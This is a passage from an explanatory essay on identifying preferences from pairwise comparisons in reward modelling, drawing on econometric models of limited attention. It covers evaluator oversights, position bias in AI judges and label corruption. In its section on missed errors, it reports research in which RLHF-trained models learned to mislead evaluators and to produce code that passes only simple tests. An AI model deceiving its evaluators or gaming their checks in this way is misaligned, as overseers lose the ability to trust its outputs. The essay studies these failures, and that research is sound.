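# What economic models of limited attention show about identifying preferences from pairwise comparisons

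## How do reward models infer preferences, and when is a preference identifiable?

Reward modelling is a technique for training AI systems on judgements of quality when nobody can write the standard down as a rule. An evaluator, either a person or an AI model, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores responses so that the differences between scores predict what evaluators choose. They then train a language model to produce responses that score highly.

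Reward models are usually trained by treating each choice as a noisy measure of what the evaluator values. Economists and marketing researchers, who have worked with similar data for much longer, have reasons to distrust this interpretation. A shopper who never buys a certain breakfast cereal may dislike it or may never have looked at it, and the sales records are the same either way. Econometricians have since proved under what conditions choices can distinguish the two explanations. Similarly, an evaluator who picks a response with an error may have cared little about the error or missed it.

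### From comparisons to scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on written demonstrations. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's expected score from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. Comparisons are useful because most people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities like tone and creativity have no single correct version to copy.

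The running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asks a chatbot whether it knows who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking recent sources. The evaluator prefers the second reply. The training record contains only the prompt, the two replies and the choice, so it doesn't show whether the evaluator knew who held the office or simply liked the fuller answer.

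To turn such records into scores, developers mostly use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that an evaluator chooses response B over response A as

$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,B)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,B)-r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

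Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing B (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing B to the probability of choosing A) equal B's reward minus A's reward.

For example, a reward model might score two answers to the question of whether coffee raises blood pressure. Answer A is fluent and confident but relies on a journal article that does not exist. Answer B is plainer and cites a real article. If A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.3, the difference is 0.3, and the model predicts that about 57% of evaluators will choose B, since $1/(1+e^{-0.3})$ is about 0.574. A difference of zero would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%.

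Training infers rewards from the observed choices. It adjusts the reward model's parameters to make those choices as probable as possible, by maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over all the comparisons. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y)=\eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that a language model computes from the prompt and response. Fitting the weights $\eta$ is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single score, and train the entire model on the comparisons.

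Developers now train models with automatic checks as well as pairwise comparisons. When a maths problem has a known answer, a program can check a response against it without an evaluator. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Where and What to Reward?* that developers use such verifiable rewards mainly for reasoning and preference-trained reward models mainly for open-ended conversation, and that production systems often combine the two. In experiments on a small open model, they kept a set of questions from many subjects fixed and replaced the automatic check with a reward model. The maths scores barely changed, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended conversation, rose from 35.1% to 47.8%. That benchmark uses an AI model to judge pairwise comparisons, so an error that both the judge and the reward model's evaluators tend to miss would not have lowered the score.

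People still supply some of the comparisons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the paid workers who help improve its models. AI models supply other comparisons. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents a method in which a language model learns to judge by training on synthetic judgements, then provides the reward for training another model.

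### What unlimited data would settle

If 100 evaluators voted on the coffee answers, the share choosing B would usually land within about ten percentage points of the true 57%. With 10,000 evaluators, it would usually land within one point. Identification concerns the uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited votes. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) asks what we can learn about a quantity once we know the population distribution behind the data. A quantity is identified if the choice probabilities, together with the assumptions, determine it uniquely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between A and B is identified because only a gap of 0.3 produces a probability of 57.4%.

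Data often narrow a quantity to a range without fixing its value, in which case econometricians call the quantity partially identified. Suppose that evaluators skip one comparison in ten and that nobody knows how they would have voted. Among those who do vote, 57.4% choose B. If all the skippers had chosen A, B's overall share would be 51.7%; if they had all chosen B, it would be 61.7%. The Bradley–Terry gap for the whole group therefore lies between 0.07 and 0.48, and collecting a million more votes under the same conditions would not narrow that range. Assuming that skippers resemble voters brings the estimate back to 0.3, but that single value then comes from the assumption rather than from the data alone. Molinari recommends starting with what the data alone imply, adding assumptions one at a time, and reporting how much each one narrows the range.

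Reward modelling also suffers from a shortage of labels, because a pair of responses typically gets only one vote. Taken by itself, a single vote for B is best fitted by an infinitely large gap in B's favour. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, discusses this problem in an appendix. Fitted gaps stay finite mainly because neural networks tend to give similar responses similar scores. More votes per pair would solve this problem, but not the ambiguities that follow, which remain even if every evaluator reads everything with perfect care.

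### What stays open under full attention

Adding 100 to the scores of both coffee answers raises them to 101.0 and 101.3, but the difference is still 0.3, so the predicted share is still 57%. Developers could add a different constant for every prompt, replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y)+c(x)$, and no comparison between responses to the same prompt could distinguish the new scores from the old ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this result as a proposition. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and never interpreting the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

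The free constant does little harm in the final stage of training, because it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally and doesn't change which one is best. But it matters when someone compares scores across prompts. For example, if a developer discards every training example that scores below 2, the pairwise comparisons cannot justify that threshold.

The scale of the reward is open too. To see why, imagine that an evaluator's impression of each response equals its reward plus a random error, and that the evaluator picks whichever response makes the better impression. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, write out the case in which the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, with spread $b$:

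$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,B)-r(x,A)}{b}\right).$$

A reward gap of 0.3 with a spread of 1 predicts that evaluators will choose the higher-reward option 57% of the time, and so does a gap of 3 with a spread of 10. The choices reveal only the ratio of gap to spread. The standard formula sets $b$ to 1 by convention, so it measures reward in units of the evaluators' noise. This matters when developers combine rewards from different sources. In two of their training runs, Yin and colleagues combined a reward model with automatic checks whose top score was 1. They divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the two closer to a common scale, but comparison data could not have determined the right divisor.

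Even the ratio between two reward gaps depends partly on the assumed shape of the noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair with a 95% majority has ten times the reward gap of a pair with a 57% majority. If the noise is normally distributed instead, as in the psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model, the ratio is about nine.

The formula also doesn't determine where the noise comes from. In one derivation by Sun and colleagues, each annotator makes a firm choice based on a personal bias, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the task. They add that the same formula can be derived with the randomness in the individual comparison. A 57% share could therefore come from evaluators who have firm preferences but disagree with each other, or from evaluators who all waver.

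If $b$ is the same for every comparison, the ranking stays the same because every gap is scaled by the same factor. If some comparisons are noisier than others, as can happen when attention is limited, a fitted gap of 0.3 may correspond to a true gap of 0.3 on one pair and of 3 on another.

### Links between prompts

The free constants would cause less trouble if evaluators regularly compared responses to different prompts, because each such comparison would link two constants. These links arise on their own in the setting where Bradley and Terry's method works best. For example, Sun and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots, has ranked 130 models using more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 contests per model. These contests connect all the models, directly or through common opponents, so only one constant remains free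 for the whole ranking.

In a reward model's training set, by contrast, each response usually appears in only one comparison, against one other response to the same prompt. A dataset with 100,000 prompts and two responses to each is in effect 100,000 two-player tournaments. No observed comparison links one tournament to another, so if every response had its own free score, there would be 100,000 free constants, one for each tournament.

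The reward model links different prompts by using the same features for all of them. In the weighted-sum version, one set of weights $\eta$ applies to every prompt. If evaluators tend to prefer answers with a citation when the question is about coffee, the weight on having a citation goes up for questions about tax law as well. Sharing features in this way lets a reward model score a response that nobody has compared with any other.

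Sharing features has limits because the formula subtracts one response's reward from the other's, so any feature with the same value for both responses cancels. The topic of the prompt is such a feature, so the comparisons contain no information on whether a typical answer about medicine is worth more than a typical poem. *ResponseRank* gives a similar example in which evaluators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, so the data provide no basis for a difference in score between a poem and a program. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that pairwise comparisons identify only those directions of the weights that affect reward differences. Sun and colleagues argue for asking evaluators to compare responses to different prompts, which would supply some of the missing information, but evaluators usually compare responses to the same prompt.

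A reward model also spreads evaluators' mistakes through the features that answers share. If evaluators in the coffee example favor answer A for its fluency because they never discover its false citation, the model will give fluency extra weight and score fluent answers higher, even on subjects where no evaluator was deceived.

### Noticing and valuing

Economists usually assume that a person looks over the available options and takes the one they value most. As Molinari recounts, the econometrician Charles Manski pointed out in 1977 that researchers often observe what people chose and what the options were like, but not the set of options they were choosing from. Even when researchers know which options were available, they may not know which ones a person evaluated. At one extreme, the person weighs every option and the choice reveals what they prefer, while at the other they consider only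 the option they take and the choice reveals nothing about their preferences.

Two terms keep the cases apart. The menu is the set of options on offer, which in a pairwise comparison has two members. The consideration set is the part of the menu that the chooser takes into account. Manski proposed that decision makers draw their sets from some unknown distribution, and this leads to a formula in two stages:

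$$P(j) = \sum_{C \ni j} \pi(C)\, P(j \mid C).$$

Here $\pi(C)$ is the probability that the person considers exactly the set $C$, and $P(j\mid C)$ is the probability that they choose option $j$ from it. The sum runs over all consideration sets that contain $j$. For the coffee answers it has only two terms:

$$P(B) = \pi(\{B\}) + \pi(\{A,B\})\,P(B \mid \{A,B\}).$$

Only the last factor depends on preference, and both $\pi$ terms describe attention. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which $\pi(\{A,B\})$ equals 1 and the last factor is logistic.

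*An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990), a marketing paper, explains why a rational consumer might leave some brands unexamined. Evaluating a brand takes effort, which the consumer weighs against the expected gain from having more brands to choose from. The paper also derives separate criteria for deciding whether to evaluate a brand, continue considering it, and consume it. An evaluator paid by the comparison faces much the same trade-off between effort and a better decision, except that someone else bears the consequences of a poor choice.

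Reviewing the marketing literature, Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) cite evidence that models with a consideration stage often describe and predict choices better than models without one. They also note that some studies measured consideration directly while others inferred it from the choices. An inferred consideration set is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, and Molinari writes that researchers have often adopted these assumptions because they deliver a unique answer, with little support from the data.

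### Three ways to miss a false citation

Most of this literature treats attention as a question of which options a person considers. In a footnote to *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) state the accompanying assumption that someone who considers a product observes all of its relevant attributes. That may be tolerable for insurance plans with a posted price, but it is much less tolerable for a page of text that contains a false claim. The coffee answers show attention failing in three different places.

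An evaluator may read answer A, find it convincing, and vote for it without opening answer B. Their consideration set is then {A}, and the vote contains no information about how they would have ranked the pair.

An evaluator may consider both responses but fail to notice a feature. For example, they may read A and B in full but never look up the citations. Whether a citation is genuine is a hidden attribute, meaning a property that an evaluator learns only by checking. They compare the answers on what they can see and choose A because it is more fluent.

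An evaluator may instead process the evidence only roughly. They search for A's article, skim the results, see a real paper with a similar title, and become only faintly suspicious. This suspicion tips them slightly towards B, but far less than knowing that the article does not exist would have.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, offers a formula for rough processing. Call the value that an evaluator would assign after taking in everything relevant the informed reward, and write $\Delta$ for the difference in informed reward between B and A. Then

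$$\text{log-odds of choosing B} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

The attention multiplier $\beta$ is the factor by which attention scales the informed difference. The default tendency $\eta$ (a single number, unrelated to the weights above) is a pull towards one response for reasons other than its informed reward, such as a habit of picking whichever answer appears first. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no default tendency, an informed difference of 3 produces log-odds of 0.3. Algebraically, $\beta$ plays the same role as $1/b$ did for the noise scale. If $\beta$ were the same for all pairs, it would only rescale the reward, but there is little reason to expect this because a false citation takes more effort to detect than a spelling mistake.

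Suppose B's informed reward exceeds A's by 3, so fully attentive evaluators would choose B 95% of the time. Each failure can lower that rate to 57%, as in the original example. Fully attentive evaluators would also choose B 57% of the time if the two answers were almost equally good.

| Informed difference | What the evaluators do | Calculation | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | All take in everything | σ(0.3) | 57% |
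| 3 | 60% consider both answers; 40% read only A | 0.6 × 0.953 | 57% |
| 3 | 40% check the citations; 60% do not, and choose B 32% of the time | 0.4 × 0.953 + 0.6 × 0.32 | 57% |
| 3 | All check, but roughly, with a multiplier of 0.1 | σ(0.1 × 3) | 57% |

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, and proves that comparison probabilities alone cannot in general separate reward from attention and default tendencies. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to this pair would assign a gap of 0.3 in all four cases, which is a tenth of the informed difference in the last three.

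The four cases would produce different choices if the answers changed. When 40% of evaluators read only A, no improvement to B can lift its share above 60%, whereas under rough processing a large enough difference would win over nearly everyone. Making B more fluent would sway the evaluators who skip the citations but not those who never open B. Identification results rely on such contrasts, and each requires a particular kind of variation in the data. The percentages in the table are invented, but researchers have measured how often evaluators overlook errors in real answers.

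## What do evaluators overlook when they compare AI answers?

Paid evaluators rarely seem to ignore one of the two answers entirely. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this by asking crowdworkers to rate 900 chatbot outputs, two at a time, and adding some pairs in which one output was a decoy, the answer to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated the decoy below the other output more than 97% of the time. If people who hadn't looked were guessing, and so were right half the time, they produced at most about 6% of the ratings. The test was easy, though, because a reader can spot an answer on the wrong subject within a line or two. The crowdworkers also had to score both outputs, whereas someone who only has to pick a winner can stop after reading one.

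### Missed factual errors

Factual errors were much harder to catch. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told language models to answer cautiously, to answer assertively, or gave them no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, marked which outputs contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves.

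| Tone of the outputs | Crowdworkers reported a factual error in | The researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive outputs contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. They were asked directly about errors and not about how much the errors mattered, so they had missed the ones they didn't report. They earned £0.60 a pair and a median of just over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error.

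In the same paper, a separate group gave each output an overall score, and factual errors lowered that score far less than refusals to answer did. These raters may have cared little about accuracy, or they may have missed the errors. According to the appendix, people who had just worked through the error checklist gave overall scores that tracked the errors more closely, which favours the second explanation. But they may also have learned from the checklist what the researchers cared about.

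In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues had a language model write two answers to each of 100 factual prompts. They then put between one and three mistakes, such as wrong names, numbers or dates, into one answer of each pair. Three non-expert annotators called 18% of the comparisons ties and chose the more accurate answer in 76.8% of the rest.

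At least two explanations fit that figure. Annotators may have spotted the errors in 54% of these comparisons, always voted against the answers containing them, and chosen at random in the rest. Or they may have spotted every error and given it a modest weight, equivalent to a reward gap of 1.2. The first seems more likely because the two answers differed in little else, but we can't confirm it from the votes.

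The same problem arises with AI judges. In the same study, GPT-4o, now an old model, agreed with the correct ranking 63% of the time when prompted only to choose the better text. With a longer prompt that included an instruction to write its own answer for comparison, it agreed 78% of the time. The model had the same knowledge both times, so the longer prompt may have led it to check more facts or penalise errors more heavily.

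In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid evaluators more for correct verdicts, which largely rules out the evaluators' preferences as an explanation for their errors. A model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Each of 35 evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, earning $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. When the model was wrong, evaluators sided with it 46.7% of the time before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and 70.2% afterwards, although the model had barely become more accurate. The reward model used in that training had been trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

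These readers had good reason to care about accuracy, so their mistakes came mostly from what they failed to take in. The three-minute limit made mistakes likely, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people can read in that time. The reference answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

Wen and colleagues also gave ten students ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. In a pilot, students had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers then trained a model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests, and the share of faulty programs that students approved rose by 18.3 percentage points. The students tested the programs, but often with inputs too simple to expose the fault, which resembles the rough processing in the coffee example.

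### Confident tone

An assertive style could win votes because people like it or because it discourages them from checking. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately. Each of 800 crowdworkers read one piece of AI reasoning about whether an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. They then reported whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

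Participants flagged an error in 69% of the passages with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those that left out a crucial step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound passages, so some of their detections were probably false alarms. A confident tone lowered the log-odds of flagging an error by 0.49, enough to turn a 50% chance into 38%. It had no measurable effect on agreement or trust, so in this experiment tone affected scrutiny without making the verdict more attractive. Because participants judged single passages, the result doesn't show how much tone would affect a choice between two answers.

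### Citations and length

Most evidence on style comes from votes, which don't record what people noticed. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 public votes on answers from chatbots that search the web. They added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model and used a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported the claim raised an answer's chances of winning (a coefficient of 0.285), but irrelevant citations raised them almost as much (0.273). Voters may not have opened the links, or they may have seen that the citations were irrelevant and not minded.

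Experts voted differently in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where 102 researchers compared answers to questions about the scientific literature. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. In the initial set of 20,832 votes, supporting citations helped an answer (0.155), while irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt it by about the same amount (−0.154).

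This penalty is stronger evidence about attention than the lack of one in *Search Arena*. Evaluators can hardly penalise a bad citation unless they notice it or another flaw that accompanies it, whereas the lack of a penalty could mean either that they didn't notice the citation was bad or that they didn't care. The researchers' votes were also stable. A second expert agreed with the first 82% of the time, and experts who repeated a comparison at least two weeks later made the same choice 94% of the time. Two experts can still agree and be wrong if they overlook the same mistake.

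Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found that experts also penalise answers whose in-text citations don't match their reference lists. The finding comes from 169 comparisons by annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them. Evaluators could see this mismatch without opening a source, but catching a fabricated article with a tidy entry in the reference list would take more work.

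Longer answers also tend to win more votes. In *Search Arena*, the coefficient for length was 0.334, so an answer one unit longer on the normalised scale would win 58% of otherwise even contests. The coefficient in *SciArena* was 0.141. Voters may be using length as a shortcut, but longer answers may also contain more of what they want. Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the *SciArena* votes, controlling for each answer's unique content, among other things. The researchers who had voted no longer showed a preference for length, which suggests that they had been rewarding the extra material. Under the same controls, two of the four AI judges still strongly favoured longer answers.

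Other AI judges show little preference for length. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer response won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. Formatting can also sway votes, so for *SciArena*, Zhao and colleagues instructed the models to write plain text and had another model standardize the formatting. This keeps bold type and bullet points from influencing the votes, but it also means that *SciArena* can't measure how much they would have influenced experts.

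### The order of the answers

Many AI judges change their verdict when the same two answers swap places. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports results for four judges that each saw 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times on 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%, the lowest and highest shares of the four. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order decided between 8% and 84% of choices, depending on the run, with a median of 40%.

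Recent models vary just as much in how order affects their choices. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), models chose which of two attributes a future update should improve. Swapping the order of the attributes made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Terra's choices but reversed nearly half of Claude Sonnet 5's decisive ones.

The favoured position also differs. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). The AI annotator in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) leaned towards the second, agreeing with human labels 63% of the time when the human-preferred response came first and 69% when it came second.

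People seem less sensitive to order when they compare AI answers. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, human evaluators and the AI judge were both over 90% consistent when the options were flipped. In *SciArena*, the researchers who served as evaluators chose the response labelled A 9,107 times and the one labelled B 9,392 times, although the totals could also be close if some individuals favoured A and others favoured B.

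An order effect shows that a judge favours one position by default, but not how much of the difference between the answers the judge noticed. In Xing's formula, the log-odds of a choice are $\eta+\beta\Delta$. If $\eta$ is the judge's default preference for one position, the judge will tend to choose that position in both orders whenever $|\eta|>\beta|\Delta|$. This can happen because the answers are almost equally good, which makes $\Delta$ small, or because the judge noticed little of a large difference, which makes $\beta$ small.

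*Utility Engineering* (2025) favours the first explanation. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Treating such responses as indifference gave a better fit to the model's other choices. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) likewise found that GPT-4 contradicted itself more often when its scores for the two answers were close. But its scores would also have been close if it had overlooked a large difference between the answers.

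Close calls are unlikely to explain all of AI judges' sensitivity to the order of answers. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, separated pairs that human annotators found easy to rank from pairs they found hard. Across the study, the AI judges' order sensitivity only partly tracked this difficulty. For translations from English to Chinese, the judges gave the same verdict after the order was swapped only about two-thirds of the time.

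### Changed and corrupted labels

Evaluators can also fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 crowdworkers to compare 20 pairs of AI responses each. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. The crowdworkers didn't object in 91% of the 200 swapped trials. In 42 trials, they gave reasons drawn from the response they had rejected.

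The experiment mainly suggests that an explanation given after a choice is a poor guide to what drove it. It does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, or even that the crowdworkers overlooked something when they compared the responses. They could have compared both carefully and then missed the swap, especially as the second page showed only one response. In 69 trials, their reasons still matched their original choice. Some AI judges had a similar weakness. DeepSeek-R1 accepted a false account of its choice 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasoning was in view, and 51.7% of the time when it had given a choice without reasoning.

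Wu then measured how much wrong labels damage a reward model by reversing labels at random in a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses in a model with 86 million parameters, while halving it in a model with 2 billion parameters took 32.6%. Yet with 20% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on untouched comparisons fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Both models are small by current standards, and the original labels already contained some errors.

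The Bradley–Terry model helps explain the contrast. If 95% of evaluators prefer response B to response A, the reward gap between them is 3. Reversing 16.3% of the labels at random lowers B's share to 80% and the fitted gap to 1.4. B still scores higher, so a measure of accuracy that checks only which response scores higher doesn't change. The reversals also shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. A gap of 0.3 falls to 0.2, so the larger gap goes from ten times the smaller one to about seven times.

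Random reversals are relatively harmless because most evaluators still choose the same answer. Wu found that reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Errors from inattention can be even more damaging if they favour the same kind of answer each time. In the coffee example, evaluators who skip the citations choose B only 32% of the time. If every evaluator skipped them, the reward model would put A ahead by about 0.75, even though B's informed reward is higher by 3. The model could still appear accurate, because the comparisons held back for testing would contain the same mistake.

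## What does a choice reveal if one response may not have been considered?

Choices from different menus can sometimes expose a mistake that all comparisons of one kind share, which collecting more of those comparisons cannot do. Economists have worked out when this is possible for the simplest failure of attention, in which a person picks from a menu without considering one of the options. If a person considered only the option they took, their choice reveals nothing about their preferences, so economists have to make assumptions about attention. Most of these describe how attention changes when an option is removed from the menu.

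### Removing one option

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, start with a person who always picks their favourite among the options they consider. They assume that if the person overlooks an option, removing it doesn't change which options they consider. Writing $\Gamma(S)$ for the consideration set from menu $S$,

$$\Gamma(S \setminus \{y\}) = \Gamma(S) \quad \text{whenever } y \notin \Gamma(S).$$

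"Revealed Attention" uses the term "attention filter" for a rule under which removing an option the person did not consider leaves the set of considered options unchanged. Someone who looks only at the first page of search results follows such a rule. So does someone who decides what to examine by weighing the time and effort of inspection against the likely benefit.

An evaluator might choose A when shown the two coffee answers and C, a clumsier version of A, but choose B when shown only A and B. If they had overlooked C on the longer menu, removing it would have left their consideration set unchanged, and they would have chosen A again. They must therefore have considered C, and since they chose A anyway, they prefer A to C. In general, a person prefers $x$ to $y$ if they choose $x$ from a menu and switch to something else when $y$ is removed.

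These choices don't show whether the evaluator prefers A or B. The evaluator may prefer B but have overlooked it among the three answers, or prefer A but have overlooked it in the pair.

With enough menus, however, a chain of such inferences can overturn the preference that a choice from a pair suggests. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket customer who visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. She ranks four products, from best to worst, $t$, $x$, $z$, $y$. The shop puts $y$ and $z$ in the first aisle whenever it has them, $x$ doesn't fit beside $y$, and $t$ goes there only if space remains. When the shop stocks just $x$ and $y$, she buys $y$ because she never sees $x$. When it stocks all four, she buys $z$. If $y$ sells out, $x$ moves into the first aisle and she buys $x$ instead, so she must prefer $z$ to $y$. If $z$ sells out as well, $t$ moves in and she buys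 $t$, so she must prefer $x$ to $z$. She therefore prefers $x$ to $y$, although she buys $y$ when the shop stocks only those two.

### When attention varies

Evaluators don't overlook the same things every time. Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *A Random Attention Model*, let attention vary from one occasion to the next. Write $\pi(T \mid S)$ for the probability that a person considers exactly the set $T$ when the menu is $S$. The paper's main assumption, monotonic attention, is that removing an option outside $T$ never makes $T$ less likely:

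$$\pi(T \mid S) \le \pi(T \mid S \setminus \{y\}) \quad \text{whenever } y \notin T.$$

Now the evidence that $x$ is better than $y$ is a fall in $x$'s share when $y$ disappears. To see why, divide the choices of $x$ from the full menu into those where the person considered $y$ and those where they didn't. Every consideration set without $y$ is still possible after the removal and at least as likely as before, so those sets produce at least as many choices of $x$. Any fall must come from occasions when the person considered $y$ and chose $x$ anyway:

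$$P(x \mid S) - P(x \mid S \setminus \{y\}) \le P(\text{considers } y \text{ and chooses } x \mid S).$$

Suppose A wins 50% of the votes against B and C together, but only 40% against B alone. Then evaluators considered both A and C and chose A at least 10% of the time, so A is better than C.

This pattern can't occur if everyone considers the whole menu and picks their favourite. In that case, adding C can take votes from A but can't give it any. Economists call this property regularity, and Cattaneo and colleagues prove that preferences can be inferred under monotonic attention only if choices violate it.

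Monotonic attention may be a poor assumption for people who have a lot to read. It implies that someone who always considers only A on a long menu will also consider only A on a shorter one, even though the shorter menu leaves more time for each answer. *Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that people are at least as likely to consider each remaining option when the menu shrinks.

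Under attention overload, the same shares for A, 50% on the longer menu and 40% against B alone, support a different conclusion. If A were better than B, evaluators comparing just those two would choose A every time they considered it. They would consider it at least as often as on the longer menu, where they chose it 50% of the time, so its share would be at least 50%. Its share is only 40%, so B must be better than A. Monotonic attention instead uses this drop to compare A with the answer that was removed.

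Both papers begin with a single person choosing repeatedly, or with people who share one ranking and differ only in attention. Neither description fits evaluators well, because they often disagree about quality. *A random attention and utility model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2022) extends monotonic attention to people with different preferences. It still requires some variation in menus and adds a condition that keeps the distribution of preferences stable.

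### Why forced choices from pairs reveal nothing

Suppose evaluators choose A over B 70% of the time. To test whether A is better, we would remove B and check whether A's share falls. But evaluators who must choose something will choose A 100% of the time when it is the only option. A's share therefore cannot fall, whatever it was originally, and the same is true of B's share if we remove A. A single evaluator also cannot switch to another response when only one is left. Pairwise comparisons therefore cannot produce the signs of preference that *Revealed Attention* and *A Random Attention Model* rely on.

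Votes on A against C wouldn't help, because neither pair can be formed by removing an option from the other. The test in *Attention Overload* can't be used either, because it requires comparing a pair with a longer menu.

Any ranking of the responses is compatible with any set of forced choices from pairs. If A gets 70% of the votes against B, evaluators may have considered only A 70% of the time and only B the other 30%. This explanation satisfies both monotonic attention and attention overload, whichever response the evaluators would prefer if they considered both. The same kind of explanation works for every other pair.

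Cattaneo and colleagues restore some information by adding an assumption about pairs. They choose a threshold $\phi$ of at least one half and assume that

$$\pi(\{A,B\}) \ge \frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,\max\big\{\pi(\{A\}),\, \pi(\{B\})\big\}.$$

If $\phi$ is two-thirds, evaluators are at least half as likely to consider both answers as they are to consider only A, and likewise for only B. Any majority above two-thirds then reveals the better answer. Suppose 70% of evaluators choose A. If B were better, everyone who considered both would have chosen B, so the 70% must have considered only A. At least 35% would then have to consider both, but only 30% of evaluators remain, so A must be better. With the same $\phi$, a 60% majority would not reveal which answer is better.

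With $\phi$ at one half, evaluators consider both answers at least as often as either one alone, and every majority reveals the better answer. That assumption may be reasonable for paid evaluators, but the result also requires them to share a ranking, and it gives only the order of the two answers, not how far apart they are. The votes could contradict the assumption if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by more than the threshold. Checking for such cycles requires votes on all three pairs, which ordinary preference datasets rarely include.

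### Noticing each answer independently

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, make a much stronger assumption about attention and can therefore infer much more. In their model, a person notices each option $j$ with its own probability $\gamma_j$. This probability doesn't depend on the rest of the menu, and noticing one option doesn't make the person more or less likely to notice another. The person then picks the best option they noticed, so they choose $j$ when they notice it and miss everything better:

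$$P(j \mid S) = \gamma_j \prod_{k \text{ better than } j} (1-\gamma_k).$$

Sometimes the person notices neither option and makes no choice, like a shopper who leaves empty-handed. Recording those occasions affects what we can learn about preferences.

Suppose first that evaluators must always vote, and flip a coin if they notice neither answer. A 60:40 majority for A then fits both rankings:

| Better answer | Chance of noticing A | Chance of noticing B | A's share of the votes |
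|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.4 = 60% |
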